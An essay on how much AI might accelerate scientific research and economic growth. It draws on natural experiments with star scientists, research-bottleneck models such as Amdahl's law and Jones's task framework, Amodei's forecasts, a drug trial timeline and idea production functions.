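Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

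The stars do not seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal medical research grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The evidence is correlational, with more newcomers arriving where the star had been more eminent.

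The study does not show that science gains when its best people die. The newcomers gave up work in other subfields to enter the star's, so they did not publish more in total. They also entered in the largest numbers where the star's own research had been slowing, so the study provides little evidence of what the star had contributed twenty years earlier.

### Dismissals in Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" staff from the universities. By the end of 1934 German universities had lost about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians. Einstein and von Neumann were among them. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody.

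*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used this unevenness to study the scientists who stayed, with records from every German university between 1925 and 1938. Losing colleagues in their own department did not make them less productive, even when the colleagues had been outstanding. An earlier version of the study, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), also examined coauthors, who often worked at different universities. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years.

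The main weakness of this evidence is that the Nazi dictatorship changed much else about university life at the same time. Waldinger checked research funding and the number of committed Nazis in each department, and neither seemed to explain the results. The departments also lost everything the dismissed scientists would have written there, which the finding about colleagues does not measure.

Doctoral students suffered much more than established colleagues. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) followed people who took doctorates in mathematics and measured the quality of their professors by citations. A rise in quality of one standard deviation, a typical difference between departments, increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, when the average was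 about 11. Students are still learning how to choose the problems and methods that established scientists already have. Some of the effect may have come from famous professors helping their students find jobs, which would do less for mathematics as a whole.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the destruction of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop persisted. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Department output includes the missing scientists' own work, so the result is compatible with the finding that their colleagues' output did not change.

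This comparison is less encouraging for an AI without a laboratory than it looks, because German universities could replace what the bombs destroyed. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital* that basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. Machines such as particle accelerators are harder to buy, and physics depends on them far more now than it did in the 1940s.

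### Arrivals in America

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied the effect of gaining scientists, which studies of losses can't show directly. They compared American patenting in the fields of chemists who fled to the United States with that in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new inventors entered them. The output of those already active changed little.

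Émigrés might have done best in fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, the study also used the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, whether or not they reached America, and still found a large increase. A more basic limitation is that patents measure inventions somebody hoped to sell. The number of patents can rise without any new scientific understanding, and an important theory may lead to none.

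Newcomers entered a field both when an expert arrived in America and when a star died. These findings can both be right. The émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had, which gave other people a reason to enter their fields. The stars in the later study had already published their methods and built a circle of collaborators, so an outsider had less to learn from their presence and more reason to avoid competing with them.

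Research gained less from the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the arrivals published less, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss but did not greatly increase the total. Mathematics needs no laboratory, but university jobs and space in leading journals limited it because they had not grown to match the number of good mathematicians.

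### How long would others have needed?

If one person misses a discovery, someone else may still make it. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once the groundwork for a discovery exists, it does not depend on any particular genius.

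The sociologist Robert Merton accepted most of this but still thought genius mattered. The Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made, but it took about thirty of them to match his whole list. By the same reasoning, a machine could speed up a field considerably even if people would eventually have made all of its discoveries themselves.

The speed-up depends on how many others are close. If n groups are working on a problem and each has a chance p of solving it in a given year, the expected wait is about

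1/(n × p) years.

With ten groups and a 5% chance each, that is two years. With one such group it is twenty.

Einstein's discoveries probably differed a great deal in how soon others would have made them. Marian Smoluchowski published a similar theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, in 1906, a year after Einstein. Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity in 1905, and Einstein later said that the theory had been ripe for discovery. General relativity had fewer independent rivals. David Hilbert was working on its equations in November 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on it that summer and was building on Einstein's ideas. Without Einstein, special relativity might have come a few years late and general relativity a few decades late, although nobody can check either guess.

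Lists of simultaneous discoveries can overcount or undercount them. They may include two findings as the same discovery when one lacks the central idea, as with Lorentz's equations and Einstein's theory. They also miss near-discoveries, because a scientist who reads the answer in a journal usually stops looking for it. No list can include what nobody has discovered yet, which is where a new kind of mind might help the most.

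### From one person to many copies

All of these studies measured changes far smaller than the one in the thought experiment. Some followed the loss of a single person, and even the dismissals and migrations, which drastically changed some departments and fields, did not multiply the number of scientists by a thousand. The scientists studied were also not all at Einstein's level; the "stars" in the American studies came from roughly the top 5% of life scientists. A machine as good as Einstein might therefore have a larger effect than the estimates suggest, but the effect would not grow in proportion to the number of copies. A second copy would know the same things and probably overlook the same things, so it should add fewer new ideas than a second person would.

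The 5% and 8% figures are also hard to scale up, because they compare a star's coauthors with other scientists competing for the same grants and places in good journals. Some of what the coauthors gained may have been taken from those other scientists. If every scientist had the same brilliant adviser, that part of the advantage would disappear and only the improvement in their work would remain.

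The finding most likely to apply to a machine is that ideas do not depend on sharing a building. Neither the American coauthors nor the German colleagues benefited measurably from working near a great scientist, so a system that can only hold a conversation loses less by its confinement than one might expect. But the conversation has to be substantive, since coauthors linked to the star only by appearing together in the middle of long author lists had no net loss after the star's death.

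A machine's speed would help its collaborators less. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors' output took several years to fall after they lost a star scientist partly because they were still working through the star's last insights. If that is right, good ideas were already arriving faster than people could use them. A machine that produced ideas a thousand times faster would add to the backlog unless it could also do the follow-up work.

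After a star's death, total output stayed flat because the newcomers to the star's field had limited time and had to drop other research. Copying an AI could remove that limit, since a copy can enter one field without another copy leaving its own. This is the best reason to expect more from AI than from one extra star. The AI's price also matters because grant money is limited too. The 112 stars who died suddenly had received an average of about $11 million each in federal grants, which other scientists could have used. Cheap reasoning would free some of that money, but much of a life scientist's grant pays for staff, animals and equipment, which the AI's experiments would also need.

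The stars apparently discouraged outsiders without trying to, so an AI could do the same even though it has no career to protect and no reason to resent a rival. Tao fears that AI will overtake people working on a promising problem, which suggests that it could discourage mathematicians. This would harm research if it kept away people who bring ideas from other fields, because the models that Mishra and colleagues tested were weak at using such ideas.

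The benefits to students and to American inventors are harder to extend to a confined machine. It could suggest a dissertation topic and criticise a draft, but nobody knows whether students would learn as much from a tutor that could write the whole dissertation. An émigré chemist could show a colleague at the bench why a reaction kept failing, whereas the machine would have to explain it in words and somebody else would have to run the reaction. When German departments lost a tenth of their scientists, those who remained still had laboratories to work in. With a thousand times as many minds and the same number of laboratories, laboratories would be in short supply, and none of these natural experiments comes close to showing how much research would then get done.

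## How much faster research goes when thinking is cheap

A laboratory with a thousand new minds but no new equipment would finish its thinking almost at once and then wait for its experiments. How much faster its research would go overall depends on how much of its time was previously spent thinking, and on whether more thinking could replace some of the experiments.

### If every experiment still has to happen

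Suppose a project takes a year and thinking fills a share p of it. Thinking here covers anything a machine could do without leaving its computer, such as reading, calculating, planning and writing. The rest of the year goes on growing cells, building instruments or waiting for patients to recover. If thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so it runs

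1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computer's work does little if the other parts stay slow.

| Share of time spent thinking | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

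When thinking takes up half of a project's time, making it ten times faster already brings most of the possible gain. Even a project that is 99.9% thinking would run only about 500 times faster with Aaronson's simulated Einstein, which supports Pinker's remark that data accumulate at the world's pace.

Once thinking is much faster, experiments take up nearly all the remaining time. In the 90% project, halving the length of the experiments would raise the overall speed-up from 9.9 times to almost 20 times. A very fast thinker should therefore put much of its effort into making experiments quicker.

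p is hard to estimate in a given field, even with timesheets. A biologist who reads papers while the cells grow saves no time by reading faster, so the real gain may be smaller than the formula suggests. But it could also be larger, because the formula assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before, and a better thinker would skip some of them.

### If thinking can take the place of experiments

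Economists have a standard way to describe two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let T be the amount of thinking, E the amount of experiments and R the research they produce:

R = [aT^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much thinking matters relative to experiments. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ%. This elasticity is high for a chemist who can calculate a molecule's properties instead of making the molecule, and low for a doctor who needs to know whether a drug causes liver damage after a year.

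Take a = 0.5 and E = 1, and start from T = 1, so that R is also 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/T).

However large T gets, R never exceeds 2. This is the formula for the speed of a project again, with p = 0.5 and s = T. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | R when T = 10 | R when T = 1,000 | R with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
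| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The speedup has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but that ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. So two people who agree that experiments are a bottleneck could still disagree about whether cheap thinking would double the pace of research or multiply it by sixteen.

Simulation is the most obvious way to replace an experiment. Researchers would first have to check a simulated cell against real ones, as Kevin Kelly objected, but once they trust the simulation, they can use it for thousands of later questions. So σ may be low when a field starts using simulations and higher ten years later.

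### What is known about σ

The best-known estimate comes from 2019 work by the economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) reports that they studied hundreds of fields of science and invention and concluded that σ is below 1 in every one, with a median of about 0.5.

Ahmadpoor and Jones compared teams made up of different people, so their figures measure how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. A missing particle accelerator may hold a project back in a similar way, but 0.5 doesn't measure how well thinking replaces experiments, or what a boxed Einstein could do without a laboratory.

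In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) also argues from the history of research tools. Statistical software can analyze a million observations in seconds, a task that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economists spend much of their time on such analysis, yet he sees no sign that they now understand the economy ten times faster. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, but astronomers still do not know what dark matter is.

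This seems right but incomplete, and Jones admits that the pace of economics is hard to measure. The effect of a tool also depends on how scarce its contribution was before. With σ at 0.5, raising T from 0.01 to 1 multiplies research by about fifty, while raising it from 1 to infinity only doubles it. The telescope probably gave astronomy a gain more like the first. A field with a lot of data and very few people able to interpret it could therefore gain far more from cheap thinking than a typical field.

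In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) use a formula that predicts larger gains. They multiply together a team's productivity at four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing a test and carrying it out. A thousandfold improvement at any one stage therefore makes the team a thousand times more productive overall. The economists use the formula to study fairly modest changes, and expect some stages to depend on human judgment for the next ten years or so. The choice of formula matters less for small improvements, but for very large ones, multiplying the stages is hard to reconcile with what happened when calculation became almost free.

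### Jones's model of a research budget

Jones's 2025 paper asks what a laboratory should do with a fixed budget as machines improve. It makes four main assumptions:

1. Research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
2. The laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar.
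3. It divides its money so as to make the fastest progress, at wages and prices it cannot change.
4. Tasks combine with σ below 1, so one neglected task holds back the rest.

Wages make up around two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones takes machines' share as one third. At that share, making every machine 1% more productive speeds up progress by only a third of 1%. If σ is 0.5 and the machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks, progress runs

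(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25

times as fast. The simple time formula with p = 1/3 would give 1.5. Jones gets 1.5 × 1.5 because the laboratory gains twice. The machines' tasks stop holding it up, and it can also move the money it spent on them to the people doing everything else, whose budget grows by half.

The limit of 2.25 is still too high for AI alone, because it assumes that telescopes and centrifuges also become infinitely good. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

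Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. When people keep a share h of their present tasks and the machines are infinitely productive, the limit is

1 / ((2/3) × h)².

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones counts AI as transformative in a field if it makes progress there ten times as fast, a higher threshold than the threefold to fivefold rise in productivity growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. However intelligent machines are, they must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to reach Jones's threshold. Beyond that point, the intelligence they need falls quickly as they take over more tasks. Machines that do 60% of the tasks must become roughly a hundred times more productive, but at 80% about ten times is enough.

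In the talk, Jones applies this to servers full of hyper-intelligent AI researchers. If more than half of what human researchers do cannot happen inside a computer, then with σ at 0.5 even an unlimited number of these AI researchers would not speed up research tenfold.

How much a superintelligence would speed up research depends on the field. It could speed up pure mathematics and software enormously, because almost all the work is thinking. AI research may also benefit greatly, since its experiments run on computers. Drug development and particle physics would gain less because they depend on physical experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* likewise expects that automated research into chips, robots and medicine will most likely be limited by how many experiments laboratories can run.

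Jones also points out that a student who answers 98% of exam questions correctly gets an excellent mark, because an exam adds up the answers, but a rocket with 2% of its parts missing doesn't fly. AI that performs very well on average may therefore add less to a long project than its benchmark scores suggest, unless someone catches its mistakes.

The model's weakest point is that it takes the list of tasks as given. Good ideas in science often make a task unnecessary. Jones can describe this as automation, since the people who did the task can do something else, but his model cannot predict how often it will happen. The optimists' case depends mainly on the hope that it will happen often.

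### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei makes that case in most detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on a task for weeks without help. Millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," run at once, each ten to a hundred times faster than a person. The AI has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell human staff which experiments to run, so it is much less isolated than the phrase "Einstein in a box" suggests.

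Amodei argues that such a system would not transform the world in days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a task when other things stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In biology he names three main limits: cells and animals take time to grow, clean data are scarce, and living things are so complicated that the effect of any one part is hard to isolate. Rules and paperwork also slow clinical trials.

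He expects these limits to hold intelligence back at first, but expects it to gradually find ways around them, except for physical laws. An AI could develop cell tests that replace animal tests, design a better measuring instrument, or help reform the trial system. In the formula, σ would be low in the first year and rise over the following decade.

Dario Amodei forecasts that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If AI only made the thinking ten to a hundred times faster, a project would go ten times faster only if thinking originally took more than 90% of its time. So his forecast relies on AI avoiding many experiments or running many more of them side by side.

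Amodei gives several reasons to expect this. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. The projects are often cheap, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

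CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems that better thinking would speed up research. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but did not propose that they were a defence against viruses until 2005, and confirmed it by experiment in 2007. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Biologists could compare the sequences with known viruses on a computer, and a better thinker might have done it sooner. But researchers spent some of those 25 years finding facts that nobody could have deduced.

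Amodei does not expect a hundredfold acceleration. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, although the average pace could be the same. Some experiments have to follow one another, so parallel work can produce more results without producing the first one sooner. If a discovery needs five rounds of experiments and each round takes a year, a thousand laboratories could make a thousand discoveries in five years, but none in the first year.

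Jones and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei's AI is a "virtual biologist" that performs, directs or improves nearly everything biologists do, so it would easily pass Jones's threshold if it really took over those tasks. But an AI that directs a task takes over only the thinking. If it tells a technician to feed some mice, the technician still has to feed them, unless a robot can do it.

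The more recent essays are mostly about risk and timing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) discusses the dangers of the same technology and asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the country of geniuses was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for another year or two.

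Some of Amodei's forecasts for medicine have become less careful. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, reports that he told investors in a November video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, quotes another video in which he said it might take five, ten or fifteen years and that he didn't know exactly. The second version better fits the reasoning in his 2024 essay. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, which is a reason to give the essay more weight than the investor video.

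### Are people already close to the limit?

All of these calculations assume that more or better thinking keeps helping, even if bottlenecks hide the benefit. Some people doubt this. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suggested in March 2026 that intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns information into ability, and that this efficiency has an upper limit. He compared improving it to "making the ball rounder": once the ball is nearly round, there is little room to improve. Chollet thinks smart people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will also have more speed and memory. But he adds that people can get much of that benefit from ordinary computers.

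The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about prediction. They think many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", which is due to chance and can't be removed by skill, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained teams. The investor Clifford Sosin thinks the limit is "contact with reality", because a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones.

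A coin that may be biased illustrates all three arguments. After 100 tosses, the best possible estimate of its chance of landing heads is typically off by about 5 percentage points. A competent statistician can already make that estimate, and a genius could not improve on it, which is Chollet's point. Someone who knew the coin was fair would still guess the next toss correctly only half the time, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Halving the error in the estimate would require someone to toss the coin 300 more times.

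Chaotic systems have a similar limit, as Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Small errors in measuring their starting conditions grow exponentially in a forecast. If an error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

The coin example overstates the doubt, because experiments, unlike coin tosses, can be designed well or badly. Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a disease in a laboratory strain of yeast, and a biologist can switch off any group of genes and see whether the disease disappears. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. Switching off half of the remaining candidates each time takes ten. Good reasoning can't replace the experiments, but here it cuts their number by 98%. It can't cut them further, since ten yes-or-no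 answers are the fewest that can reliably identify one gene in 1,000. Whether abundant intelligence would help a field much therefore depends on how inefficient its current experiments are.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence that even in an experimental science, people can be far from the limit of what can be worked out from existing information. It learned from protein sequences and structures that biologists had already collected, and it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling. In mathematics, the results of 2026 leave little doubt that human experts were nowhere near the limit. This would not surprise Sosin, because he counts mathematics among the subjects where the gaps between facts are easy to fill.

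Noah Smith takes the doubt about diminishing returns seriously but thinks AI could transform science anyway. Language models learned to use patterns in human language that linguists never managed to reduce to simple rules. Smith suspects that turbulence, new materials or even economies follow similar patterns, too complicated to explain in a textbook but regular enough to use. If so, Chollet's teams of people with ordinary computers could not keep up with AI, because their members could not explain such patterns to one another. This is still a hopeful guess, based mainly on the example of language.

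Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence concerns single events, such as elections, but much of science is about averages. A doctor cannot predict whether one patient will recover, but a large enough trial can show that a drug helps. Chance means the trial needs more patients and takes longer.

### What sped up in 2026

Mathematics has the closest thing to a measured acceleration. By djbinder's count, the most-discussed open problems were solved over six months of 2026 at 16 times the rate of the best earlier year, and at more than 60 times the average rate from 1992 to 2025. The time formula predicts a gain of this size for a field where p is close to 1, at least if we leave out the time people need to understand the proofs.

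Evidence from the laboratory sciences is mostly about single steps. Co-Scientist and Robin sped up the work that comes before experiments, but the experiments took as long as usual. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports Amodei saying that scientists working on protein folding, drug design and cancer genetics were doing research with Claude in a fraction of the time it used to take. He added that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials would still take time. These reports come from the company that sells the tool. A better test would be to assign similar projects at random to teams with and without AI, and record how long each team took to reach a result that others could confirm.

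Research can move quickly from the computer to the laboratory, as one discovery shows. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that in September about 950 AI agents, working mostly on their own, searched an enormous database of DNA and found a group of enzymes that resembles CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. If CRISPR's history is a guide, finding out will take experiments with living bacteria, and the system may turn out to have no use.

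People who develop drugs are more sceptical. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had tested about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had independently produced a working drug. Ramesh also notes that most of Anthropic's own drug research has not reached human testing. Leiden's test is fair evidence against claims about existing products, but weaker evidence about Amodei's country of geniuses, which would be far more capable than those companies' software.

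### A drug that has to wait for its patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, started the project in 2019. Its software picked an enzyme to block and proposed molecules that might block it. The company settled on one of them after about 18 months, while this stage often takes several years.

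After safety tests, doctors gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This was encouraging, but only 18 people received the highest dose. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, had received the drug on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

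The whole project would take about eleven years, including the year and a half spent on design. If a boxed Einstein had designed the same molecule in an afternoon, patients would get it after nine and a half years, making the project about 1.16 times as fast. Hassabis has suggested that AI could cut drug development from ten years to months or even weeks. For a drug like this one, that would require a very different way of testing.

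The trial is slow because the disease is. Without treatment, a patient may lose around 200 millilitres of lung capacity in a year, or about 4 in a week, and two measurements of the same person on different days can easily differ by more than that. Trials of earlier drugs for the disease followed patients for a year. A shorter trial is possible with more patients, but the numbers rise quickly. To have a good chance of detecting a difference, each group needs roughly

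16 / d²

patients, where d is the difference between the groups divided by the normal variation among patients. If d is 0.2 after a year, each group needs 400 people. After six months the difference is only half as large, so each group needs 1,600, and finding them takes time as well. No number of patients would reveal in six months a side effect that appears after ten.

Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. He is partly right, since by the formula a drug with a d of 1 needs only 16 patients in each group. It would also take less time to show that a drug quickly restored lost lung capacity than to show that one slowed the decline. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. But infections were so common in 2020 that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. To test a drug that prevents a slow decline, researchers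 have to wait until the untreated patients get worse, however good the drug is.

AI could still shorten the wait by finding suitable patients, handling the paperwork, or looking for an early sign in the blood that predicts how the lungs will be a year later. Researchers would have to check that sign against patients followed for the full year, so it would save little time on the first drug and much more on later ones. Research may also be limited by what people will accept. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar problem with AI products, which need testing in real use even though people may be reluctant to be test subjects.

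Good reasoning can't replace the trial either. Pamrevlumab and ziritaxestat, two earlier drugs for the same disease, also had a plausible theory and promising results in small trials, but both failed in Phase 3. If rentosertib succeeds, doctors could start prescribing it in 2029 or 2030.

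## How research gains become economic output

A discovery raises economic output only when people use it to make more or better things from the same labour and equipment. Economists describe this link with an equation for total factor productivity, the A in the textbook formula for output. According to the equation, a jump in research makes an economy grow much faster for some years, then leaves it richer but growing at its old rate. AI could break this pattern if the extra output paid for still more research. It could also raise output much less if the economy is short of something other than ideas.

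### The idea production function

The equation is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research input and δ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. With β at zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same rate for ever, as in the 1990 model that later won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize. With a positive β, the same researchers add a smaller percentage each year.

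Computer chips are the best-known case of a positive β. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same tendency everywhere they looked. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said their result for the past century was that research input has to grow three times as fast as productivity. Growth is steady only when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so if λ is 1, β is about 3.

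Suppose research input grows by 3% a year and productivity by 1%. AI then permanently raises research input to ten times what it would otherwise have been.

| Years after the jump | Productivity growth per year | Productivity relative to no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.72 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.15 |

Growth jumps from 1% to 10% a year, falls by more than half within five years and eventually returns to 1%. Productivity ends up 2.15 times as high as it would have been. This is the cube root of 10, because growth only returns to 1% once A³ is ten times what it would have been. By the same rule, a thousandfold increase in research would make productivity ten times as high, and the 2.25-fold speed-up in Benjamin Jones's example would raise it by 31%. These are still large gains, since productivity growing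 at 1% a year takes about 77 years to multiply by 2.15.

Trammell doubts the first row of the table because the equation lets progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers start at once. However many engineers a factory brings in to improve an assembly line, there is a limit to what they could achieve in five minutes. If λ is 0.5, growth at first jumps to about 3.2% instead of 10%. But the long-run gain is still 2.15 as long as research input has to grow three times as fast as productivity, so duplication delays the benefit without reducing it. Trammell adds that AI might suffer less from duplication than people do, because one large artificial mind could divide up a project more easily than thousands of separate brains.

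In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while workplaces were still installing it. The electric dynamo had a longer effect, because it kept improving and let factories rearrange their machines. The microscope made research itself more efficient. They conclude that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope, and they expect inventions like the microscope to bring a sustained rise in growth.

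In the equation, a better research tool, such as the microscope, raises δ. A tenfold rise in δ has the same effect as the tenfold rise in R in the table. If β is 3, the extra growth fades over a few decades unless the tool keeps getting better.

### When output pays for more research

In the example, research input jumps once and then grows at its old rate. It could grow faster than that if a richer economy bought more research, which would make the economy richer again. This loop is weak today because researchers' wages rise along with everyone else's. If output per person and wages both double, the same share of output pays for the same number of researchers. AI systems that do research run on chips and electricity, so an economy that doubled its output could run about twice as many.

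The strength of the loop would depend on α, the share of income that goes to capital. With a constant number of workers, λ at 1, β at 3 and α at one third, a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output by 1.5%, because a richer economy also builds more capital. If research input also rises by 1.5%, productivity gains another 0.5%. The next two rounds add 0.25% and 0.125%, and the gains keep halving, so the total rise in productivity approaches 2%, double the original gain.

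If machines take over so much of the economy's work that α reaches 0.8, a 1% rise in productivity raises output by 5%, and 5% more research raises productivity by about 1.7%. Each round is bigger than the last, so growth keeps accelerating until the economy runs short of something the formula leaves out, such as land or energy. Growth switches from fading to accelerating when α passes two thirds.

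Because α describes the whole economy, a boxed Einstein could do all of the world's research and still leave α almost unchanged. People would still do the driving, nursing and building, and the feedback loop would gradually weaken. In this model, growth keeps accelerating only if machines also do most of the ordinary work.

### Research or everything else?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use historical data to reach a similar view. They argue that the "country of geniuses" is the wrong picture of AI's future because research contributes less to growth than people assume. US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and total factor productivity by 0.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits research by private companies with only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Adding public research brings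 this to 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half of that growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing methods.

They then compare what AI could add through labour and through research. An extra 1% of labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is around five times the effect of an extra 1% of research. If research explains all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, an extra 1% of research raises output by about 0.3%, still only half as much as labour.

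This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because adding 1% to all labour takes far more workers than adding 1% to research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. If the 1% increase in all labour has five times the effect but takes 20 times as many workers, each extra worker adds roughly four times as much in research as elsewhere. But much of that benefit goes to other companies and may take years to arrive, so an employer has less reason to pay for it. Their argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of what AI companies will sell than as a judgment of where AI would do the most good.

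The answer changes again if AI workers become extremely numerous. Ten times as much research would eventually make output a little over twice as large, by the more generous estimate. Ten times as much labour of every kind would make output about four times as large, even without any new capital. Neither figure captures the full benefit of something like a drug that gives retired people ten more healthy years, which may add little to output even though many of them would prefer it to a larger economy.

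Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate most ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. These judgments are guesses, and a count of tasks does not show how long each one takes. They also judged that planning and directing a study requires more than reasoning, but this work looks much closer to what AI agents can do in 2026.

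Mathematics has not followed the order Erdil and Barnett predicted. Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that few people expected AI to affect mathematicians before truck drivers, and that long-distance trucking in the United States employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago. But mathematics is a small and unusual part of research. In medicine, where people still run experiments and treat patients, their prediction has been more accurate.

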